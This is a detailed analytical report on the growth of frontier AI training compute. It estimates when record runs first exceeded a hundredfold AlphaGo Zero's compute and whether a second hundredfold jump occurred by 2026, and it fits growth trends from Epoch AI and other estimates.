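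Longer training probably accounts for most of that remainder. At 25% utilisation, 10,000 V100s would have needed about 12 days to train GPT-3, while 25,000 A100s at one-third utilisation would have needed about three months to train GPT-4. Part of the jump therefore came from developers' willingness to tie up an expensive cluster for months, which depended on their budgets as much as on the hardware.

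Commercial demand made that decision easier. By spring 2024, Rahman and colleagues had catalogued 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Companies working without academic partners had built 71 of the 81, and 69 of the 81 were language models. Developers published two models above that threshold in 2020 and more than 40 in 2023. Many went into products, such as GPT-4 in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT.

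OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, and PaLM was older still. Revenue from the chatbot's success could therefore only have affected later runs. The investment behind the first hundredfold jump was based on expected revenue, with help from wealthy partners. Sevilla and colleagues note that Microsoft had given OpenAI $500 million in cloud computing credits.

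### March or December 2023

Lyzhov estimated in 2021 that an experiment 100 times the size of GPT-3 would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. A run of roughly that size arrived before the end of 2023. The exact month in which the record passed 100 times AlphaGo Zero depends on the baseline:

| Baseline (FLOP) | Hundredfold line (FLOP) | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | First crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
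| 1.6 × 10^23 (OpenAI's chart) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 131x | 313x | March 2023 |
| 2.1 × 10^23 (Lyzhov's comparison) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 100x | 238x | March 2023, by no margin |
| 3.0 × 10^23 (round figure) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 70x | 167x | December 2023 |
| 3.4 × 10^23 (full count) | 3.4 × 10^25 | 62x | 147x | December 2023 |

No other model that Epoch AI lists for 2023 changes these dates. The closest are OpenAI's November update, GPT-4 Turbo (2.2 × 10^25 FLOP), and Inflection AI's Inflection-2 (1.0 × 10^25 FLOP).

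December 2023 is the better date for the first run above 100 times AlphaGo Zero, because the details in DeepMind's paper support a baseline of about 3 × 10^23 or slightly more. Using the AlphaGo Zero value from OpenAI's chart gives March 2023, almost nine months earlier.

### What the error bars do to the verdict

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP labels the two estimates that decide the date, for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, as low-precision. The GPT-4 figure rests on secondhand reports. *Compute-intensive models*, an online table with notes on how each estimate was made, gives GPT-4 a 90% confidence interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes both the low line and the high line.

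If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale and centred on 2.1 × 10^25, GPT-4 has about a 70% chance of having passed the low threshold and about a 17% chance of having passed the high one. If the estimate is too high by a third, GPT-4 would be below both thresholds.

Inflection AI, a competitor of OpenAI, provided a partial check when it said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 10^25 FLOP. If both are right, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a minimum well above the low line but below the high one. This is weak support, because Inflection AI may have been relying on the same rumours as everyone else.

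Epoch AI estimated Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training compute by combining two methods, one based on benchmark scores and one on what it knew about the hardware. When it tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 2.6 × 10^25 operations for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, when the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25, and more than four times the true value for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. Gemini 1.0 Ultra would fall below the high line if its estimate were too high by a factor of only 1.5.

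The hardware does not settle the question either, because Google DeepMind has not said how long the run lasted. Google's TPU v4 has a peak speed of 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so 57,000 of them at 40% utilisation would take about 92 days to reach 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. In 60 days they would perform 3.25 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the high line.

*Compute-intensive models* grades the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra as speculative, which on Epoch AI's scale means a margin of a factor of 31 either way. Taken literally, that margin gives only a 57% chance that the run passed 3.4 × 10^25. But the grade is a broad category, and if the estimate is about as good as the one for GPT-4, the chance rises to 77%. Counting GPT-4 as well, and assuming the errors in the two estimates are independent, the probability that at least one of the two runs passed the high line in 2023 is between 65% and 81%.

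Llama 3.1 405B sets a firmer limit on the date, because Meta published its parameter count and number of training tokens. The usual rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 112 times the high baseline. The record should therefore have passed 100 times AlphaGo Zero by the model's release in July 2024, even if every estimate for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra is wrong.

Measured from announcement to announcement, the hundredfold jump from AlphaGo Zero took five years and five months if GPT-4 completed it, six years and two months if Gemini 1.0 Ultra did, and six years and nine months if we count only a proven case, the first being Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4 finished training seven months before its announcement, but AlphaGo Zero's training also ended before DeepMind announced it, so measuring between the ends of training would shorten the GPT-4 interval by less than seven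 months.

By any of these dates, the hundredfold jump took well over three years, because the compute record at most doubled in the first 31 months. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which came three and a half years after GPT-3, then used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-3.

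## Judging whether a second hundredfold jump followed within three years

The three-year period for a second hundredfold jump starts when the first jump was completed. If GPT-4 completed it, the period ended in March 2026. If Gemini 1.0 Ultra did, it ends in early December 2026. The largest run with a reported figure is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well below every mark in the table. So nobody has shown that a second jump happened, but ruling one out is harder because developers now disclose very little about their largest runs.

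| Meaning of the second jump | Deadline | Compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times GPT-4 | March 2026 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| 10,000 times AlphaGo Zero, low baseline | March 2026 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 100 times Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2026 | 5.0 × 10^27 |
| 10,000 times AlphaGo Zero, high baseline | December 2026 | 3.4 × 10^27 |

The baseline chosen for AlphaGo Zero's compute determines both the compute required for the second jump and the deadline. GPT-4 completed the first hundredfold jump only if AlphaGo Zero's compute was near the low end of the published range, so anyone who uses the low threshold of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP also has to use the March deadline. Combining that threshold with the December deadline would be inconsistent, and would also give a 2026 model its best chance of passing. The lowest threshold consistent with the December deadline is a little over 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, because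 the baseline has to be above 2.1 × 10^23 to rule out GPT-4 as the first crossing. DeepMind's paper supports a baseline nearer 3 × 10^23, which requires about 3 × 10^27.

If only Llama 3.1 405B is accepted as proof of the first jump, the three-year window for the second closes later, in July 2027, and the second jump requires a training run of 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in February 2025, was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Its estimate is about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI trained the model on roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, so Epoch AI's estimate implies a longer run or higher utilisation.

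Grok 4 followed in July 2025. Epoch AI started from the known details of Grok 3's training and scaled them up using xAI's public statements, which it describes as "often vague". This gave an estimate of 246 million H100-hours, costing about $490 million. Epoch AI puts the total at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 24 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 10 times that of Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

The hours and the total don't match well. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so 246 million hours at full speed would come to 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A total of 5 × 10^26 implies 57% utilisation, above the 30–50% typical of large runs. xAI may have done some of the work with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. If it didn't, the total is probably too high. At 40% utilisation, it would be 3.5 × 10^26.

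The hours also limit how much compute Grok 4 could have used. Even with 8-bit numbers and perfect utilisation, which no real run achieves, 246 million H100-hours would yield only about 1.75 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI would have to be badly wrong about the hours or about GPT-4 for Grok 4 to have used 100 times GPT-4's compute. If the compute estimates for the two models each have a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, and the errors are independent, the chance that the true ratio reached 100 is about 6%.

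In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its research still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but this may have been out of date. The same summary put the largest known data centre at 700,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power), although Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* had put SpaceXAI's Memphis site at 1.1 million in August.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

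GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Each previous whole-number generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much as the one before. If GPT-5 had kept to that pattern, it would have completed the second hundredfold jump by itself, seven months before the three years ended. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts an on-trend GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, and 100 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 would be twice that.

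This conclusion comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which gives no FLOP total for either model. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, at around $500 million, but uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining in a worked example. At Grok 4's cost per operation, $200–500 million would buy about 2–5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 10 to 24 times GPT-4. This conversion is crude because OpenAI and xAI may have paid quite different prices for compute.

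In Epoch AI's explanation, most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, which covers everything done to the model afterwards, including reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, developers found new ways to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Tripling the post-training budget now improved a model at least as much as tripling the much larger pretraining budget. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs as well as one that previously needed $200 million and $2 million.

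That explains how a smaller run could beat GPT-4.5, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself and got a better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and it needs high-quality data, which takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

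OpenAI may also have wanted a model cheaper to run. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller model to imitate it.

OpenAI's total budget for research compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates based on projections by the news site The Information. Experiments probably made GPT-5 more expensive to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and a year later OpenAI said that training GPT-6 Astra was its largest run ever.

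### How reinforcement learning changes the count

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Any further tripling of post-training would then take nearly as much compute as tripling the whole run, so Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much more than a year.

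Even for Grok 4, the best-known case, reinforcement learning's share of training compute is uncertain. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used 10 times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. At the launch, xAI indicated that pretraining compute was the same for both. If so, the difference between Epoch AI's totals for the two models, about 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP, is all extra reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning as a whole made up about 9% of Grok 4's total. But the totals are so rough that the true difference could easily be several times larger.

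Equal chip time for Grok 4's pretraining and reinforcement learning would not imply equal FLOP, although some observers took xAI's statements to mean that the two stages used equal compute. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers one token at a time, which leaves the chips idle more often. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15–35% in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, a chip does half as many operations per hour in reinforcement learning, so equal time would make that stage a third of total FLOP.

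Epoch AI's database, as copied on DataHub, lists post-training compute in a separate field. AlphaGo Zero's baseline includes self-play, so a fair comparison with a recent model should add that model's post-training compute to its main figure. For GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, this would barely change the total.

Counting reinforcement learning does not make the 2025 models a second hundredfold jump. A developer that used 5 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining would need 3.2 times that amount in reinforcement learning to reach a total of 2.1 × 10^27, and nine times that amount to reach 5 × 10^27. If reinforcement learning ran at half as many operations per hour as pretraining, it would take 6.4 times as long as pretraining on the same chips to reach the lower total, and 18 times as long to reach the higher one.

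### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after the March deadline but before the December one. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said the training run was the company's first on that many GPUs but would not discuss the model's size or architecture.

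*AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) relays figures for total training compute from a *New York Times* article of 15 October 2026, which reported 18 quintillion calculations for OpenAI's first GPT model and "nearly an octillion", or just under 10^27, for GPT-6 Astra. Parekh describes the increase as fifty-million-fold, which gives 9 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra. The figure for the first GPT matches Epoch AI's, so the newspaper may have used Epoch AI's estimates. At 9 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-6 Astra would have used 43 times as much compute as GPT-4, 18 times as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and between 2,600 and 5,600 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

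The hardware provides a partial check. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said OpenAI's model was trained on "~100K+" Grace Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* (2026) at one point calls these 100,000 server racks, but that must be a mistake. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that about half that many GPUs would need ten gigawatts.

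Two sources suggest how fast such chips run in training. The Russian news report *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) describes a test in which Nvidia trained a 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 of its GB300 chips at 1.06 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Epoch AI's article on decentralised training assumes 30% utilisation for the related GB200, which works out at 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. The table applies both speeds to 100,000 chips.

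| | Nvidia's test | Epoch AI's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 1.06 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| Total after 90 days (FLOP) | 8.2 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Total after 180 days (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Days to reach 2.1 × 10^27 | 229 | 150 |
| Days to reach 3.4 × 10^27 | 371 | 243 |
| Days to reach 5.0 × 10^27 | 546 | 357 |

A cluster of 100,000 chips would take 64 to 98 days to reach the reported total of 9 × 10^26, which is plausible, but the run may have lasted longer. *GPT 6*, a page on the site LifeArchitect, says training started in approximately January 2026 and pretraining ended in approximately July. If all 100,000 chips were used to train the model for those six months, the total would be 1.6–2.5 × 10^27, around two or three times the reported figure. Either OpenAI didn't use the whole cluster for that long, or the dates are inaccurate, or the reported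 figure is too low.

Even the longer run would leave GPT-6 Astra at no more than half of 5 × 10^27. Reaching that mark in six months would take 200,000 to 300,000 chips, and "more than 100,000 GPUs" would be an odd description of such a cluster. The 3.4 × 10^27 threshold is barely reachable in theory. At Epoch AI's faster speed, 100,000 chips would reach it in 243 days, and about 245 days passed between the start of January and the release. But this leaves no time for testing, and *GPT 6* lists a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August. Reinforcement learning is also slower than the speeds assumed in the table.

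OpenAI's chip count may not cover all the compute used in training. Developers can generate answers for reinforcement learning on machines outside the main cluster, as DeepMind did with self-play. Axios reports that other models had a significant role in supervising GPT-6 Astra's training, and Brockman said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. It isn't clear how much of the compute for supervision or for safety and alignment belongs in the total. Epoch AI raises a similar problem with synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to learn from, because the total could arguably include the compute that trained the first model.

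### Models that could change the answer

If OpenAI was referring to compute when it said GPT-6 Astra was its largest run, none of its runs before the March deadline used more, including any it never released. A run large enough to count as a hundredfold jump by that deadline would almost certainly have had to come from another developer.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is one candidate. Anthropic was using an early version internally on 24 February 2026, so most of its training happened before the deadline. Anthropic decided against a general release because the model's capabilities had increased so much, but GPT-5 shows that a more capable model need not have used more compute. Anthropic had told a writer quoted by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger. To meet the GPT-4 test, Mythos Preview would have needed more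 than 21 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only a year later.

At Grok 4's cost per operation, a run of 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP would have cost about $2.1 billion. Epoch AI's *Publications* page summarises an estimate that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and that its spending has grown 4x a year, which implies around $7 billion in 2025. A single run would have taken almost a third of that, although newer chips may have made it cheaper. The hardware was also barely sufficient. Going by the estimate in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data centre of December 2025 would have needed almost five months for a hundred GPT-4-scale runs.

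Anthropic's later Mythos and Fable models fall within the December window. Anthropic reports safety tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a joint system card, but safety results don't show how much compute was used to train a model.

Grok 5 could not have met the March deadline. In May 2026, SpaceX said in a filing for its stock market listing that the model was "currently being trained" at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Whether it will meet the December deadline is less clear. The blog of CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models, reports that Musk has described a target of about 6 trillion parameters and that his company aimed to release the model before the end of 2026. This is weak evidence, and a parameter count alone doesn't determine the compute. If all 6 trillion parameters were active for every token, Grok 5 would need 139 trillion training tokens to reach 5 ×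 10^27 FLOP, about nine times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. If only a tenth of them were active, as is common in mixture-of-experts models, it would need about 1,400 trillion.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, was one of the two top models on Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026. If OpenAI made it by training GPT-6 Astra further, Epoch AI's rule would count all the earlier compute towards the new model's total. Starting from 9 × 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would still have had to add 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP to reach 100 times Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute. Doing that in the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra's release and Epoch AI's test of its successor would have taken about 390,000 chips at the faster speed in the table. Huang has said that 400,000 are planned, so nearly all of them would have had to be running from the first day.

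Google's Gemini 4 is the hardest to rule out, because the known limits of OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's clusters don't apply to Google's own chips.

A model's absence from Epoch AI's records cannot settle any of these cases, because a run far above Grok 4 could be missing if its developer disclosed too little. Epoch AI had earlier projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

### The verdict on each test

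**Probably no training run reached 100 times the size of GPT-4's by March 2026.** Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate by then, fell short by a factor of 4.2. OpenAI's own statements make an earlier, larger OpenAI run unlikely, and Grok 5 was still in training. The main remaining candidates are Anthropic and Google, which would have needed a run at least four times as large as Grok 4's within eight months of Grok 4's release.

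**On the low baseline, probably no training run reached 10,000 times AlphaGo Zero by March 2026.** Grok 4 fell short by a factor of 3.2. This threshold is the easiest of the four to reach, so an undisclosed run is more likely to have passed it than the others. The low baseline is doubtful, and the March deadline applies only if that baseline is used.

**GPT-6 Astra very probably does not meet the mark of 100 times Gemini 1.0 Ultra by December 2026, and it is unlikely that any run does.** The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is short by a factor of 5.6, and the longest plausible run on 100,000 chips is short by a factor of two. Gemini 1.0 Ultra may have used less compute than Epoch AI estimates, but that would lower the mark only slightly. Gemini 1.0 Ultra must have used at least 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to count as the first crossing on the high baseline, so the second mark can't be lower than 3.4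 × 10^27 FLOP.

**The test of 10,000 times AlphaGo Zero's compute by December 2026 has probably not been met on the high baseline.** GPT-6 Astra falls short by a factor of 3.8 on the reported figure, or 3.3 with the round baseline of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The result would be close only if AlphaGo Zero used little more than 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP and GPT-6 Astra's training ran at full scale for most of the first half of 2026. Grok 5, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra could still meet this test and the previous one.

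For the December tests, the most useful figures would be the total FLOP for Grok 5, Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra and Astra's successor, with pretraining and reinforcement learning listed separately. Chip-hours, number format and average utilisation for each stage would also be enough. For the March deadline, the same figures for Mythos Preview and Google's models of early 2026 would remove most of the doubt. If any of these totals were between 1.6 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the answer would also depend on older runs. OpenAI would then have to publish GPT-4's compute, and Google DeepMind the compute for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and AlphaGo Zero's self-play.

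## Measuring the growth trend and extending it three years

Published growth rates for training compute imply a 19-fold to 1,500-fold increase over three years. Most of that spread comes from which models and years the analysts included, and little from errors in the compute estimates. Fits to data since 2020 centre on 5x a year, or 125-fold in three years. The compute used in the largest training run has grown more slowly than that, both since AlphaGo Zero and since GPT-3.

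### Fitting the line

A quantity that grows by a constant factor each year makes a straight line on a chart of its logarithm against time. An analyst therefore takes the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute and finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points:

log10(training compute) = a + b × date in years

The slope b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year, so the yearly growth factor is 10^b.

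The slope comes from a short formula:

b = Σ (date − mean date) × (log compute − mean log compute) / Σ (date − mean date)²

The further a model's date is from the middle of the period, the more the model affects the slope. Suppose seven models, one a year, lie exactly on a line. Multiplying the last model's compute by ten adds 3/28, or 0.107, to the slope, which raises the yearly growth factor by 28% and roughly doubles the three-year increase. Multiplying the first model's compute by ten lowers the slope by the same amount. Multiplying the middle model's compute by ten raises the whole line but leaves the slope unchanged.

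AlphaGo Zero made the trend line in OpenAI's 2018 analysis steeper because it was near the end of the data. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line in 2022 to the record runs, AlphaGo Zero was near the start and made the line flatter.

To measure the uncertainty, Sevilla and colleagues randomly resampled their data 1,000 times. Each time, they multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two, then refitted the line. The spread of the 1,000 slopes gives the interval. It accounts for random errors in the estimates and chance variation in which models were in the dataset, but not for the analyst's choice of sample or start date.

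### Published growth rates

The table converts each fit into a three-year increase. "Go programs" here means AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

| Fit | Period | Sample | Doubling time (months) | Three-year increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012–2017 | 15 well-known large runs | 3.4 | 1,500x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, with the Go programs | 2016–2022 | 7 record runs | 8.5 | 19x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, without them | 2016–2022 | 9 record runs | 7.5 | 28x |
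| Epoch AI, 2024, one straight line | 2010–2024 | 10 largest at each date | 5.0 | 149x |
| Epoch AI, 2024, slower after 2018, with the Go programs | 2018–2024 | 10 largest at each date | 7.0 | 36x |
| Epoch AI, 2024, slower after 2018, without them | 2018–2024 | 10 largest at each date | 5.8 | 74x |
| Epoch AI, 2024, recommended summary | 2010–2024 | several | 5.2–6.0 | 64–125x |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 2010–2025 | 428 models | 5.4 | 104x |
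| Epoch AI, current figure | since 2020 | 5 largest language models at each date | 5.2 | 125x |

OpenAI's fit matched its own period well. Sevilla and colleagues repeated it with 31 models instead of 15 and got a doubling time of 3.7 months for the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero. But the fit overestimated later growth. At OpenAI's rate, a run the size of Grok 3 would have arrived around late 2020, about four years before it did.

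OpenAI rounded its rate to a factor of 10 each year, or 1,000-fold in three years. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original chart, which gives a best-fit doubling time of 3.43 months, or 1,440-fold growth in three years. Because growth is so fast, rounding alone lowers the three-year figure by about a third.

### How the start date and sample move the answer

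The choice that most affects the result in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis is whether to allow for a slowdown in growth around 2018. A single straight line through the ten largest models at each date, from 2010 to May 2024, gives growth of 5.3x a year, or 149-fold over three years. A line that can bend gives 4.2x a year after 2018, or 74-fold over three years, so a hundredfold increase falls between the two estimates.

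The statistics favour a slowdown, since the bent line did better than the straight one in every resample of the data, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But the size of the slowdown depends on the method. If the fit also allows compute to jump suddenly at the break, the recent rate becomes 4.8x a year, or 112-fold in three years. Epoch AI settled on about 4x a year as the best description of recent growth at the frontier, but said it was not confident in this reading.

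Its tentative explanation is that researchers before 2018 used far less compute than they could have. They could scale up quickly on small clusters until runs reached about 10^22 FLOP, when they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. If that is right, the growth of the early 2010s was a one-off catch-up and should be left out of forecasts for the late 2020s.

Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, which would mean an 860-fold increase in three years. Much of that growth came from language models catching up with the largest systems of any kind. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed around mid-2020 to 5.0x a year. The 90% interval is 3.1x to 7.3x a year, or 30-fold to 390-fold over three years.

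Using all notable models gives far more data. Epoch AI's current fit to 428 of them shows growth of 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval from 4.3x to 5.2x, while the headline on the same page gives 4.4x. Over three years, the first rate compounds to 104-fold and the second to 85-fold, on either side of the hundredfold mark. However, this sample fits the question less well because it includes small university models alongside the largest commercial runs. Its slope describes the typical notable model, and the largest runs could grow faster or slower.

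The number of top models included matters less. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the slopes for the top 5, 10 and 15 models, and similar results for start dates from 2017 to 2019. But with samples this small, the test would only detect a large difference.

Estimating the trend from a hand-picked sample is riskier. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through 12 models that it calls representative, from AlexNet to estimated runs of 2026, and gets 3.5x a year, or 43-fold in three years. Using only AlexNet and the 2026 figure would give 4.3x to 4.8x a year, depending on the value used for AlexNet, so the ten models in between lowered the slope. The 2026 figure, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, is also lower than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model from a year earlier.

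Several reports give similar rates but add little evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts growth since 2010 at fourfold to sixfold a year, citing Sevilla and colleagues and Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about 5x a year and projects that the largest models of 2030 could use roughly 3,000 times today's compute, which is the same trend extended over five years rather than three.

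### Leaving out AlphaGo Zero

Sevilla and colleagues generally advise against fitting a line to record runs, because a few outliers are likely to dominate it. They think such runs reflect how much a developer would pay for a state-of-the-art result more than the general growth of training compute. When they fitted the records anyway, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero distorted the line so much that the researchers reported the result with and without the two systems.

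Without the two programs, the doubling time falls from 8.5 to 7.5 months. (The paper's table gives 8.5 months with them included, but its text gives one year.) The line also fits much better, with the date explaining 93% of the variation, up from 66%. Although both programs set records, leaving them out raises the number of records from seven to nine, because four later models that were smaller than AlphaGo Zero become record holders.

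Another reason Epoch AI gives for dropping the two Go programs from 2017 is that most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which is unlike how developers train most modern models. Including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year, which cuts the increase over three years by about half. Someone estimating the typical growth of language models has good reason to leave them out.

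The case for excluding the Go programs is weaker when the question is about the record, because AlphaGo Zero held it. A company with enough chips and a reason to use them exceeded every earlier training run more than tenfold, and the record then stood for years. A fit that leaves out both the jump and the plateau makes the record look more predictable than it was. With the Go programs included, the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months. That implies growth of anywhere from fourfold to 50,000-fold over three years, a range too wide to be useful for planning. Without them, the interval for three-year growth is about 8-fold to 63-fold.

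Growth exceeded that narrower range. When Sevilla and colleagues' data ended in February 2022, the largest training run was for Baidu's language model ERNIE 3.0 Titan, at about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Three years later, in early February 2025, the record was 50 times higher, which was within the range. xAI's release of Grok 3 on 17 February raised the increase to 350-fold.

The entries for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master in Epoch AI's table now apparently leave out self-play, so neither stands out any more. Anyone who fits a line to the current table will therefore unintentionally leave out the Go programs' effect on the trend. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the database documentation has no entry explaining the lower figures.

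### Growth of the record over three-year windows

A simpler check is to divide the record three years after a given date by the record on that date. The next table does this for every 18 October since DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. It uses Epoch AI's estimates, except for AlphaGo Zero (3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the high baseline) and GPT-6 Astra (the reported 9 × 10^26), and it leaves out the doubtful entry for FLAN 137B. The last column repeats the calculation without AlphaZero and DeepMind's other Go programs.

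| Window | Record at the start | Record at the end | Growth | Growth without the Go programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Zero | 1x | 47x |
| 2018–2021 | AlphaGo Zero | Megatron-Turing NLG | 2.5x | 99x |
| 2019–2022 | AlphaGo Zero | Minerva | 7.9x | 123x |
| 2020–2023 | AlphaGo Zero | GPT-4 | 62x | 68x |
| 2021–2024 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 58x | 58x |
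| 2022–2025 | Minerva | Grok 4 | 185x | 185x |
| 2023–2026 | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra | 43x | 43x |

The record grew at least a hundredfold in only one of the seven windows. Without the Go programs, it grew at least 43x in every window, and the plateau after 2017 disappears. Even with the low baseline for AlphaGo Zero, the record grew only 1.9x, 5.4x and 17x in the first three windows.

October is an arbitrary choice, and the results depend heavily on the start date. From PaLM in April 2022 to Grok 3, which held the record three years later, compute grew 140-fold, or 184-fold with Epoch AI's higher estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3. Starting in April 2023, just after GPT-4, gives only 24-fold growth.

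Among three-year windows starting on each day from October 2017 to October 2023, those that contain a hundredfold jump have start dates in two periods. The first period runs from December 2020 to October 2021, when Megatron-Turing NLG raised the record from which growth is measured. The second runs from February 2022 to March 2023 and ends with GPT-4's release. Together they cover about 23 of the 72 months, or just under a third. No window starting after GPT-4's release has contained a hundredfold jump so far.

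That fraction is only a rough guide to the chance of another jump. The windows overlap, and the whole period contains only three that don't, with growth of 1x, 62x and 43x. For some windows, the compute estimates are also too rough to show whether growth reached a hundredfold. Four of the seven October windows show growth between 21-fold and 470-fold, and a true hundredfold increase could appear anywhere in that range even if both estimates had Epoch AI's best grade.

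Over the full nine years, the record grew by an average of 2.4x a year, or 3.7x without the Go programs. Measured from GPT-3, which avoids the plateau, it grew by 4.2x a year up to Grok 4 and by 3.6x a year up to GPT-6 Astra. All of these rates are below the 4.64x a year needed for a hundredfold jump in three years.

Epoch AI's current figure of 5x a year is higher partly because it is based on the five largest language models at each date, and in early 2020 most of those were far smaller than GPT-3. Epoch AI states that compute among these models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which takes 5.7 years at 5x a year. The fit may therefore include little data from 2026, when the record rose more slowly, and this may also have raised the figure.

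### Extending the trend from Grok 4

The simplest projection multiplies the last well-documented record by the annual growth factor once for each year. Training Grok 4, which was released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run a hundred times larger would require 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

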